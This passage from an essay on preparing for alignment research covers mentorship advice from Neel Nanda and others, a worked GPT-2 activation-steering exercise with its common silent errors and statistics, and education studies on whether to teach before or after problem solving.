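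A mentor can also supply the research question. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, a 2025 call for applicants, Nanda explains that the skills behind research taste take a long time to learn but very little time to use. A mentor who spends an hour and a half a week with a pair of fellows can therefore choose a good problem for them, or tell them to abandon a bad one, while they do the daily work.

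Beginners can also use a mentor to develop their own taste. In *How I think about my research process*, an April 2025 post, Nanda calls what mentors provide "supervised data", the machine learning term for examples that come with the right answer. He suggests predicting before each meeting what the mentor will say, or privately scoring a list of ideas before the mentor does, and then discussing the biggest differences. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction, then stop and predict the methods and results.

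These exercises cut the wait for feedback from months to an hour, but they teach the beginner the mentor's opinion, and Nanda admits that many mentors have poor taste. *7 traps* also warns newcomers against working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help with alignment, because they won't know what a solution has to achieve. That seems a serious problem in a year-long project, though a minor one in a two-week sprint.

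### Mistakes that early starters make

Beginners often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise a bad one. Nanda thinks it is educational to be completely convinced of something and turn out to be wrong once or twice, especially in a mini-project, where the mistake wastes a few days. But the beginner has to discover the mistake to learn from it, and they may miss it because a false result can look like a success.

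He also tells researchers to be especially suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. If 30 of a beginner's 100 results are true, and 10% of the true results and 30% of the false ones are exciting, the beginner has 3 exciting true results and 21 exciting false ones. Only one in eight of the exciting results is then true, compared with 30% of all the results.

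Experienced researchers make such mistakes too. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making a model forget selected knowledge. Its inventors believed that it depended on a meaningful direction in the model's activations, but later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because any sufficiently large vector broke the model. They found this by replacing one part of the method and running it again, which a beginner can learn to do in a few days.

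Other errors are easier to miss. Open models require chat messages in particular formats, and the wrong format may corrupt an experiment's results while weakening the model's answers only slightly. General deep learning courses are unlikely to cover this, but statistics courses teach people to distrust a probe fitted to too few examples, so more preparation would prevent only some false results.

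People who start early may also repeat work that others have already done. Nanda says this is common in interpretability and that there is now little excuse for it, because language models can search the literature. Repeating work does no harm in a throwaway project, and deliberate replication is useful. Perez has noticed junior researchers making the opposite error when they see a loosely related paper and wrongly conclude that someone has already done their project. Both errors come from not knowing the literature well, which is a reason to read more once a project is meant for publication.

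Newcomers can also join a line of research as it fades. Nanda's examples include small models trained on artificial tasks, which he once studied himself, and minor improvements to sparse autoencoders. He asks people to consider this only once they reach the third stage, not during mini-projects. A newcomer who prepares for a year runs the same risk if they choose a topic at the start and don't check again.

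Neel Nanda's own advice has become dated in this way. In December 2025, he added a note to his guide about his much more pragmatic approach to research. He seems not to have written a new beginners' guide in 2026, but his newest posts use tools that were not on his 2025 list, such as the J-lens, which researchers use to read a model's intermediate computation as tokens. Someone starting now could still follow the guide's three stages but would need a more recent list of techniques.

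### Whom the advice fits

Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge, according to the short online profile *Neel Nanda*, so he may underestimate how long other people need to get comfortable with linear algebra. He has no doctorate. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that his early success was mostly luck, because he joined a tiny field just before it grew. His independent research led to a paper at a leading conference, but 80,000 Hours reports that he thinks he was lucky there too and does not recommend independent research for everyone.

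The people Nanda mentors are also a selected group. Applicants to his MATS stream spend about 12 hours on a research problem, and can study for as long as they like beforehand. Around 32 then enter a five-week online phase, and roughly eight of those continue to the main programme. In one cohort, five of the eight had minimal experience of interpretability, and Nanda said they were doing fantastically. This is decent evidence that talented people can skip specialised study, but much weaker evidence that they can skip the foundations, because someone new to interpretability may know plenty of mathematics and programming. It is also weak evidence about the people he turned down.

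Those fellows also had mentors, while most readers of such guides have none. MATS's largest programme so far, *Summer 2026*, had places for 120 fellows. Someone working alone can follow the same timetable but has to choose every question and catch every error without help, so they will probably progress more slowly than the MATS results suggest.

Nanda describes his plan as preparation for independent research and says it is often sufficient for academic labs. But most industry labs require much stronger engineering, because their researchers share a large, complex codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team rejects otherwise promising researchers. More textbooks or week-long projects would not fix this. Nanda's only suggestions are to work in larger codebases and to program with more experienced people.

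## A first experiment worked through

Nanda's exercise of making a model's answers happier is small enough to finish in a day or two, and it shows fairly precisely what a newcomer has to know beforehand. It also allows several silent errors, which produce a wrong result without an error message. The case for preparation depends largely on how many of these a beginner would miss.

### How the experiment works

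Nanda suggests practising on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and runs on a laptop. In this model, a token's activation at a given layer is a vector of 768 numbers. The later layers compute only from these activations, so if the mood of a text affects the next word, the activations must contain some trace of it.

The exercise has five steps:

1. Ask a larger language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
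2. Run GPT-2 on each prompt and save the activations at a middle layer.
3. Average the happy activations, average the sad ones, and subtract. The result is the steering vector, v = mean(happy) − mean(sad).
4. Let GPT-2 continue some new prompts while adding a multiple of v to its activations at the same layer: h′ = h + αv. Here h is the original activation, and the number α sets the strength of the push.
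5. Ask another model to rate how happy each continuation sounds, and compare the ratings with those for unsteered text.

If an activation had only two numbers, the happy average might be (3, 1) and the sad average (1, 2), so v would be (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 3.5). A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction and should make the text sadder.

The subtraction removes what the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being short English sentences. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) got a usable vector from two words, "Love" minus "Hate". With this vector, the larger GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. When they used "Love" without subtracting "Hate", the model kept producing insults.

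A middle layer is a reasonable first guess because the early layers have only begun to process the text, and a change near the end leaves few layers to act on it. But the best layer can vary with the vector. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. A vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23.

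### Three kinds of knowledge

| Step | Needed before starting | Learnable within the hour | Needed to notice a silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts | Basic Python | How to query a model from a program | What differs between the two sets besides mood |
| Save the activations | What tokens, layers and activations are | The commands of a library for examining models | How the first token differs from the rest |
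| Compute v | Averaging and subtracting vectors | How PyTorch arranges the numbers | Whether individual prompts agree with the average |
| Add αv | What the length of a vector is | How to change activations during a run | How long αv is compared with h |
| Rate the text | Why the comparison needs unsteered text | How to word the question for the rating model | What a damaged model writes, and how much ratings vary by chance |

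Someone who can program a little could learn the rest of the first column in a few days. The exercise needs no calculus because it involves no training. AI assistants can write most of the code in the second column, but they may not catch the errors in the last column.

### Errors in the vector

Nanda tells readers in a footnote to leave out the first token of each prompt because its activation is abnormal. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that tokens in the second half of a text give 56% of their attention to the first position. Blanking out the first word hardly changed this figure, but giving the first position the positional signal of the second reduced it to below 2%. The anomaly therefore comes from the position, so a different opening word would not remove it.

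A few of the activation values at that position are also enormous. Newer models have the same peculiarity. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's activation vector jumps at about the second layer, where the other tokens start attending to it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) attribute the combination of large activations and attention sinks largely to how modern transformers rescale the input to each layer.

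The first token's anomalous activation cancels in the subtraction when using the method of Turner and colleagues, who compare prompts position by position and start each one with the same special token. If a beginner instead averages over all the tokens in a prompt, it cancels only if the happy and sad prompts are equally long. Suppose the first activation has a magnitude of 3,000, the happy prompts have 8 tokens and the sad ones have 12. The first token contributes 3,000 ÷ 8 = 375 to the happy average and 3,000 ÷ 12 = 250 to the sad one, which leaves a difference of 125. For comparison, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured an average distance of about 82 between two activations halfway through GPT-2 Small. Most of this "happiness" vector would therefore encode the difference in prompt length.

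Dropping the first token takes one line of code, but other unwanted differences are harder to remove. If the language model wrote happy prompts about weddings and sad ones about hospitals, v will contain the topic as well as the mood. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this problem in a much larger version of the exercise, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics every time. They averaged activations only from the 50th token on, when the emotion should be apparent. They then ran principal component analysis on activations from emotionally neutral text and removed the main directions from their emotion vectors. A beginner can get part of the benefit by writing the prompts in pairs that differ only in mood.

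With pairs, the newcomer can also subtract the activations within each pair and measure the angle between that difference and v. If the 32 differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering succeeds more often when the differences point in similar directions. The distance between the two averages seems to be a much worse predictor. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found practically no correlation between that distance and steering success across 50 behaviours.

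*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that even a useful vector can push many texts the wrong way. If 60 of 100 continuations become two points happier on a ten-point scale and 40 become one point sadder, the average still rises by 0.8. Looking at the individual changes would reveal the problem.

### Choosing the strength

The size of the change depends on both α and the length of v, so researchers often compare the length of αv with that of a typical activation. Sofroniew and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5 in one of their main experiments. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), on steering stories between calm and stormy prose, tests eight ratios from 0.05 to 0.5. Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL's output angrier with an addition nearly ten times as long as the activation. They changed only the first few positions, which may be why the text stayed coherent.

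A newcomer who copies a value of α from someone else's code may therefore see no effect, or get gibberish. Trying many values solves this. Bas tested strengths from 1 to 20 in Llama 3.1 8B with Novak while on a research fellowship. As α increased, the desired trait typically became stronger and then weaker, while the text kept getting less coherent. For most behaviours the best value was fairly low.

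At α = 0, the steering code should change nothing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) runs this case as a control and has the model always choose the most probable token, so that chance cannot alter the text. If a beginner's text still changes under these conditions, the code has a bug. A negative α should lower the happiness score, though not necessarily by as much as a positive α raises it. In the *Typhoon* experiments, steering from calm to storm was easier than steering back.

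If no value works, the code may still be correct. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on many models and found no improvement in a large number of them. The newcomer can check the code by running it on a case known to work, such as the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL, which could save them days of looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

### Steering or damage

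A higher happiness score does not yet show that v has anything to do with happiness, because any large disturbance might change the ratings. As a control, the newcomer draws a vector of 768 random numbers, rescales it to the length of αv, and adds it in place of αv. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single one might have an unusual effect by chance.

The amount of change in the output is a poor measure of success. Turner and colleagues found that random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but had little visible effect on the meaning of the text. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports little or no effect from random directions in five of six models, so a beginner cannot assume that a random vector would have done nothing in their own model.

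Damaged text is a different problem because it can score very well. At a strength of 100, the wedding vector made GPT-2-XL write broken sentences that kept repeating "wedding", and a program counting wedding words would have rated them highly. A model asked only how happy a text sounds may also give a high score to a string of cheerful words. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 judge the trait, coherence and relevance of each answer in separate requests. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 under steering, compared with about 88 when they told the model how to behave. A beginner would see this kind of damage by reading 20 outputs. An instruction to write cheerfully is also a useful baseline, since steering isn't much of an achievement if the instruction works better.

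An effect can be real but unrelated to the quality the researcher meant to measure. *Introspection or confusion?* describes small models that became more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether they had detected an injected thought. Steering shifted their answers to a control question in the same way, so the author concluded that it was disturbing yes-or-no answers generally. The equivalent test here is to have the judge also rate an unrelated quality, such as formality.

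### A published result with the wrong baseline

Experienced researchers can get the random baseline wrong too. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported what he called pathological errors in sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite activations as a few features. Replacing one of GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's version changed the model's predictions far more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original.

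Lee and Heimersheim found that much of the puzzle came from the choice of random points. Real activations vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a completely random direction ignores this pattern. So they generated random activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction. The autoencoder's errors then had roughly the same effect as this new baseline, though the result differed between layers.

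Gurnee had already mentioned this possible problem. Heimersheim tried to solve it in earlier work with another colleague, but introduced a new fault. Their baseline moved from the current activation towards a random one, which partly erased the current activation. That changes the model's output considerably whatever the target is, and Lee and Heimersheim call the earlier baseline flawed. The mistake can be written as a single subtraction, so understanding it takes no advanced mathematics, but a person has to ask what the subtraction removes.

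The newcomer can improve the happiness exercise in a similar way by shuffling the 64 prompts, splitting them into two random sets of 32, subtracting one set's average activation from the other's, and rescaling the result to the length of v. This vector has no consistent connection with mood, but it comes from real activations. If several such vectors raise happiness as much as v does, the experiment has not shown that v represents happiness.

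### How many ratings are enough

Suppose the judge only answers whether a text is happy, and says yes to about half the unsteered ones. With n independent ratings, the typical chance error in a share p is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 32 ratings this is √(0.25/32), or about 0.088. To compare two conditions, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the root:

standard error of the difference = √(0.25/32 + 0.25/32) = √(0.5/32) = 0.125

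A rise from 50% to 60% is therefore less than one standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 42% of the time. With 200 ratings per condition, the standard error falls to 0.05, and the same rise just passes the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

But 200 is still rather few if the true effect is ten points, because the measured difference will then miss the threshold about half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the number in advance. For this case it becomes:

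n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 392

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Perez's similar rule of thumb for shortening experiments is to cut test sets to 1,000 or even 300 examples, but probably no further.

Using the same prompts with and without steering can reduce the number needed. Some prompts lead to happy text either way, and comparing the two outputs for each prompt removes that variation. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the newcomer needs half as many, or about 196. A graded score can also carry more information than a yes-or-no rating.

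Beginners can easily make the mistake of treating ratings as independent when they are not. Ten continuations of each of 20 prompts make 200 texts, but if those from the same prompt are all alike, they give little more information than 20 texts would. When Miller corrected for related questions in one reading test, the standard error was three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The study also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check that its method doesn't find a difference.

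The usual formula is also unreliable for small samples. If all 32 steered texts are happy, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 89% to 100%. Standard Python libraries compute it in a line or two of code.

Testing many strengths and picking the best can also make steering look more effective than it is. If steering does nothing and the newcomer tests eight values of α with 32 ratings each, the best value will still score about 13 points higher than the unsteered text on average. They should therefore choose α on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

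### Two more misleading scores

Perez warns about two other numbers that a newcomer might use in place of the judge's ratings. One is the loss of a classifier, such as one trained to separate happy from sad text. Its loss on new examples should be below 0.693 (−ln 0.5), the loss from giving each class a probability of 50%, but a classifier can have decent accuracy even when its loss is higher than that. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.98. Perez recommends checking both loss and accuracy.

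The other number comes from a preference model, which developers train on pairs of responses to the same prompt to predict which one people would prefer. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first response was better. To compare across prompts, Perez subtracts the score of a standard reply to the same prompt. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that people would prefer the response to the standard reply.

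### What to learn in advance

Most of these errors come from not knowing enough about vectors, chance and fair comparison, and few come from not knowing calculus or the theory of deep learning. These subjects are worth learning before the first experiment, because a beginner who has never heard of confounding or independent samples won't think to look them up. The necessary statistics fill perhaps a few chapters of an introductory textbook, and a newcomer could study them and the basic linear algebra in a few weeks.

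A checklist can replace the more specialised knowledge. A general mathematics course would not lead someone to expect a strange first token, but they can follow Nanda's footnote without understanding attention. "Try ten strengths" and "read 20 outputs" work equally well as instructions. Software can also do some of the statistics. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that uses decades-old methods to calculate error bars and sample sizes for comparing models, but the user still has to recognise which ratings belong together.

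Baselines are more powerful than checklists because they can expose an error even when the newcomer doesn't know its cause. But each baseline tests only one alternative explanation. The shuffled vector would not reveal the problem with prompt length, because a random split makes the lengths in the two sets roughly equal. Choosing the right baseline takes some understanding of what else could have caused the result, and the autoencoder study went wrong at this step too.

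A mentor helps most at this stage. Someone who has run similar experiments may ask about prompt length or the first token within minutes. But they can judge only what they see, and an average score hides garbled text and texts whose scores moved the wrong way. Newcomers should therefore bring the raw outputs to the meeting as well as the graph.

Other projects will need somewhat different preparation. For example, a newcomer who fine-tunes a model instead of steering it also needs to understand gradients and step sizes to recognise a silent error. Even then, a long mathematics syllabus would be a slow way to learn to question a baseline.

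## What studies of learning say about the order

The advice so far comes mainly from what mentors and students remember of their own training. Education researchers have run experiments on a narrower question, whether a teacher should explain a new idea before setting problems or let students attempt a problem first. They disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because nearly all of them assume that someone will eventually explain the idea.

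### Trying first, then being taught

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed a method called productive failure. Students, often working in groups, try to solve a problem that requires an idea they have not yet been taught, and produce as many solutions as they can. Most of these are wrong or incomplete. A teacher then compares the attempts with the standard solution and explains what the attempts lack.

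For example, students might have to invent a measure of how consistent a judge's ratings are. Judge A gives five similar texts the scores 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and judge B gives them 1, 5, 5, 5 and 9. Students may first try the range, but it is 8 for both judges, even though three of B's scores are identical. They may then average the differences from the mean, but the negative and positive differences cancel, so both averages are 0. The standard deviation squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root, which gives about 2.8 for A and 2.5 for B. Students who start with this formula can use it for years without asking why the differences are squared, but those who have seen the other two measures fail can understand the reason.

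Kapur suggests that a failed attempt might help because it brings to mind what students already know, shows them the limits of that knowledge, and gives them something to compare with the right answer.

The ETH article *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reported on a meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, who pooled 166 comparisons of the two orders from 53 studies. On tests of understanding and of applying an idea to new problems, students who tried first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The average student in that group would therefore score higher than about 64% of those who had the explanation first. On tests of carrying out a procedure, the difference was practically zero (−0.03 standard deviations).

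In about half of the comparisons, researchers assigned students to the two orders at random. In the rest they assigned whole classes, which sometimes had different teachers or materials. The benefit tended to be larger in these less controlled studies, though that could be chance. Sinha and Kapur also give a higher estimate of 0.87, which is meant to correct for unpublished results, although such corrections usually lower an estimate. The 0.36 is safer because the correction uses only the statistically significant comparisons, and when the true effect varies from study to study, these are mostly the ones where the method worked well.

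The ETH article also describes a course at the university where about 60% of students chose to attempt extra problems before key lectures. Their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the historical average of 55%. But students who volunteer for extra work would probably have passed more often anyway.

In an interview with Terada for the education site Edutopia, Kapur said that failure makes students aware of gaps in their knowledge and keen to fill them, but that a teacher or expert then has to explain the problem and its solution. Both groups received instruction in every comparison that he and Sinha pooled, so their meta-analysis supports giving students a problem before teaching them, but doesn't test leaving them without teaching. Someone who struggles alone with a broken experiment for a month and never finds out what was wrong has missed the second half of productive failure, which is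 the explanation.

### How problems overload a beginner

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) makes the best-known case for teaching first. Its argument starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Working memory can store about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and probably two or three if the person has to do something with them. Unless the person keeps repeating the items, almost all are forgotten within 30 seconds.

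These limits don't apply to anything already in long-term memory. Expert chess players who glance at a position from a real game can reproduce it far better than novices can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The experts are recalling patterns they have stored over years of play.

A newcomer who wants to save GPT-2's activations at one layer may have to think about the layer's name in the software library, which array dimension holds the tokens, whether to drop the first token, and what the latest error message means. Someone who has done this 20 times remembers it as a single operation and has attention left to consider whether the experiment makes a fair comparison. Kirschner and colleagues argue that searching for a solution uses the same limited capacity that learning requires. A beginner can therefore keep changing things until the error disappears, yet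 be unable to fix the same bug a week later.

They also object to the idea that people should learn a science by doing what scientists do. Researchers rely on knowledge they built up slowly, and students who copy their methods don't yet have it. This directly challenges the research-early route, at least for people who start with almost no knowledge.

In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) tested the order of the two methods on material with many parts that a learner has to consider together. In their first experiment, 64 Australian pupils aged about ten learned to find the most efficient light bulb. A bulb that uses 30 joules a second and gives out 15 as light is 50% efficient. One that uses 20 and gives out 12 is 60% efficient, but many pupils choose the first, which is brighter. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in this task. In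 a second experiment, with 71 other pupils, they gave the heat each bulb produced instead of the light, so the pupils had to do a subtraction first. This raised the count to 12.

The researchers randomly assigned pupils to work on problems for 15 minutes either before or after a 25-minute lecture. An unrelated reading task filled the spare 15 minutes, so everyone heard the same lecture at the same time. The pupils took the tests six days later in the first experiment and one day later in the second.

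| Elements | Test | Problems first | Lecture first | Effect size in favour of lecture first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Similar problems | 17.6 of 35 | 24.7 of 35 | 0.56 |
| 8 | New kinds of problem | 8.3 of 28 | 11.4 of 28 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |
| 12 | Similar problems | 21.4 of 48 | 31.1 of 48 | 0.57 |
| 12 | New kinds of problem | 10.2 of 27 | 15.2 of 27 | 0.56 |

These experiments are better controlled than most in the field, since only the order differed. They conflict with the meta-analysis less than they seem to, because Sinha and Kapur also found a slight advantage for instruction first among children of about this age. The lecture covered a common mistake but did not build on the pupils' own attempts, though Kapur considers this an important part of the method. The experiments are weak evidence that the number of elements determines which order works better, because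 the researchers tried no simple material and the advantage hardly grew from eight to 12 elements.

Kalyuga also worked with Chen and Woolcott on *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, which varied the number of elements directly and found no difference between the two orders at either level of complexity. *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (Loibl, Tillema and colleagues, 2020) found that instruction first made students more fluent in a procedure, and that delaying instruction did not by itself improve their understanding. Loibl's earlier studies had favoured trying problems first, so this result is hard to attribute to researcher bias.

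For an alignment newcomer, the procedures include indexing arrays, changing activations during a run and fine-tuning a model. None of these studies suggests that people learn such procedures better by struggling with them first, and several suggest the opposite. The evidence for trying first is stronger for concepts, such as what a standard error measures, but the benefit seems to depend on a good explanation afterwards.

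### How much guidance a project can include

Kirschner and colleagues classed problem-based learning as a minimally guided method. In this approach, which began in medical education, small groups of students work through a realistic case and study what they need for it. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* that it involves a great deal of guidance. A tutor keeps asking students to explain their reasoning, and the group maintains a whiteboard with columns for the facts of the case, its hypotheses, what it needs to learn and what to do next. Teachers also give short lectures when students need the information, which is just-in-time learning with the teacher judging the timing.

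Hmelo-Silver and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwartz and Bransford in which some students tried to explain data from real memory experiments and then heard a lecture on memory. These students learned much more from the lecture than students who heard it without having worked on the data.

The reply also cites reviews of medical training. In one from 1993, students on problem-based courses did slightly worse than others on tests of basic science and better on tests of clinical knowledge. In a 2003 review, they showed no difference in factual knowledge but were moderately better at applying it. These results resemble the trade-off that early starters in alignment accept, but students often chose their type of course, so the groups may have differed from the start.

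The two sides agree that guidance is important, which is the point that matters most for people who study alone. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues accept that there is little evidence for unguided learning from experience. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007), replying to their critics, noted that another group of defenders of problem-based learning also accepted the importance of guidance. Much of the disagreement is about which courses count as guided.

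Programmers tend to resist this conclusion. In a post for Communications of the ACM, a computing educator called the research unintuitive because it seems obvious that people learn to program by programming. The educator still accepted the research as strong evidence against the usual way of teaching, but said it offers few obvious alternatives.

One answer is to reduce the help in stages. A newcomer to steering could run someone else's code for the wedding vector, then change the prompts and the layer, and finally write the whole experiment in an empty file. Ashman and colleagues say considerable evidence supports fading guidance like this. If an AI assistant supplied the full solution at every stage, the help would not decrease.

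### When help gets in the way

Explanations that help beginners can hinder people who know more, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. Experienced learners have to read steps they already know and reconcile them with their own methods, which takes attention away from new material. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports on a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covers 60 studies and 176 effect sizes. Novices learned about half a standard deviation more when they had more assistance.

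The same reversal can apply to the order. In *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, students who knew less did better with instruction first, and those who knew more did better when they began with an investigation. So the right route could differ between people, or for the same person at different times.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a narrow kind of task, not the high-level skill of a professional. A physicist who has never programmed may be an expert in this sense at matrix multiplication and a novice at PyTorch. They should probably start with worked examples of code, but skip the linear algebra lectures and go straight to problems. A software engineer who has forgotten calculus would need worked examples of the maths, but could go straight to coding problems. Neither would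 be well served by using the same approach for every topic.

Experienced people from other fields could also misjudge which group they belong to. A senior engineer may be used to learning new tools by trying them out, which works because most new tools resemble old ones. But designing a fair experiment may not resemble anything they have done before.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

Most of these studies lasted hours or days and tested school or university subjects, so research on doctoral students is closer to the case of an alignment newcomer. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 life-science students at 53 American institutions for two years. Shortly before or after their first year, 48 of them attended a boot camp or summer programme, which typically lasts two days to eight weeks. These programmes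 often covered data analysis, programming, experimental design and academic writing.

Two experts scored research reports or proposals that each student had written alone, without knowing whose they were. Feldon and colleagues also counted publications and surveyed the students about their confidence and sense of belonging. They made 115 comparisons and found no reliable benefit of attending. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about six significant differences. They found two in one analysis and four in another, all in favour of students who had not attended, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

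With only 48 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The formula used earlier for planning the number of ratings can be turned around to give the smallest effect that a comparison will detect 80% of the time:

smallest effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

If boot camps helped as much as productive failure did in the meta-analysis (0.36), a single comparison would miss the benefit more than a third of the time, and correcting for many tests makes a miss even more likely. The study is good evidence against a large, lasting effect on these students but much weaker evidence against a modest one. The researchers also observed who attended instead of assigning students at random.

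Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work*, responded for Software and Data Carpentry, which teach short courses in programming and data management. She pointed out that the 48 students had attended programmes with different aims, so the results of programmes that taught something else could hide a real gain in writing at one that taught it. She also argued that doctoral students later learn much of the same material in their normal courses, so those who didn't attend a programme can catch up. People outside a university don't have those later courses, so a short course might make more difference to them.

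Word's evidence is mainly a survey of 530 people, 77% of whom felt more confident with the tools they had learned. Feldon and colleagues had warned about this kind of evidence, because people tend to mistake a course's intensity for effectiveness. The evidence from surgical training is slightly more encouraging. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that the courses seem to help for up to about six months, after which the effect is uncertain.

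Both sides of the boot-camp dispute agree that people remember more when they spread out their study. Feldon and colleagues cite a comparison of students who learned statistics from the same material over either six months or eight weeks. The six-month students did significantly better on the tests. This is a reason to spread statistics across the first few projects instead of finishing it in one intensive month. A newcomer who has just run 64 prompts can also practise on their own results.

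Feldon and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, based on the order in which students learn research skills. Other studies suggest that graduate students make little progress in experimental design and data analysis until they can use earlier papers to frame a question and state a testable hypothesis. This fits poorly with Perez's advice to read little, though that advice was for supervised researchers, and the studies didn't look at alignment research. Someone working alone might well benefit from studying a few papers closely before taking a course on experimental design.

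### Years of practice with and without company

Doing research does not reliably make people better at it. Feldon, Litson and colleagues tracked the written work of 297 biology students through four years of their doctorates (*Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*). Readers scored the work on 12 research skills, including the use of controls, data analysis and finding alternative explanations. In about half of the students, these skills stayed level or declined slightly. The readers saw only writing, so some of these students may have improved in ways the scores missed, such as in laboratory technique. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that taste and judgement develop automatically with practice.

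Students were more likely to improve steadily if postdoctoral researchers in their laboratories took an active part in discussions. Their odds were 4.2 times as high, with a wide confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.1. If 20% of students without such postdocs improved steadily, about 51% of students with them would. Nothing the students' supervisors did predicted their progress. Lively laboratories may attract better students, so this doesn't prove that postdocs cause the improvement. But it suggests that a newcomer should look for people a few years ahead of them to argue with, as well as for a famous mentor who can give them an hour a week.

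Differences between students also seem to grow. In slides for the National Academies, Feldon reported that strong and weak doctoral students were further apart after two semesters on every skill measured, by between 0.54 and 1.01 standard deviations, even after allowing for their earlier scores. Both groups had similar mentoring, but the stronger students made more decisions independently, and the weaker ones were less likely to see the value of routine tasks such as collecting data. This could mean that a good start helps students learn faster later, which would support studying foundations first. It could equally mean that the stronger students had more aptitude or interest, which a year of textbooks would not provide.

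Studies of undergraduates who do research early provide little evidence about which order is better, because the programmes usually teach students while they do research. *BUILDing pathways to health-related research careers in biomedical and behavioral sciences* describes a programme in which students spend about six hours a week in training and 30 to 34 hours a week on a project under a faculty mentor during their first summer. They learn to read papers and form hypotheses while they work on the project.

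The outcomes are also hard to interpret. In *Increasing STEM Skills, Knowledge and Interest Among Diverse Students*, students rated themselves higher on all 20 survey items after a nine-week summer programme. The survey compares these ratings only with the students' own earlier ones, and people who have just spent a summer on research are likely to feel that they improved.

*How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* has a better comparison, between a two-year programme and an intensive one-year version. Students in the longer programme had higher ratings of research skill and more publications and presentations, but were no more likely to go on to graduate school. The additional publications may only reflect the extra year students had to write them. To test the two routes, researchers would have to give one group a year of study and another a year of supervised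 projects, then have both do the same research task.

### Learning without a teacher

A self-taught adult differs from the people in these experiments in age, motivation and subject studied. Sinha and Kapur found few studies of postgraduates and professionals, and nearly three quarters of their comparisons were in mathematics and physics. The tests had known answers, so they could not measure whether someone chooses good questions. The first attempt at a problem often lasted less than an hour, so applying the results to a choice between one and twelve months of preparation would be a guess.

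The limits of working memory probably apply to everyone, though, and everyone probably needs an explanation after a failed attempt. The learner who got stuck on Hilton's alignment exercise never received one. Learners can get one from a guided exercise or a replication. They can also get one by predicting a paper's methods before reading them, as Nanda suggests, if the paper used good controls.

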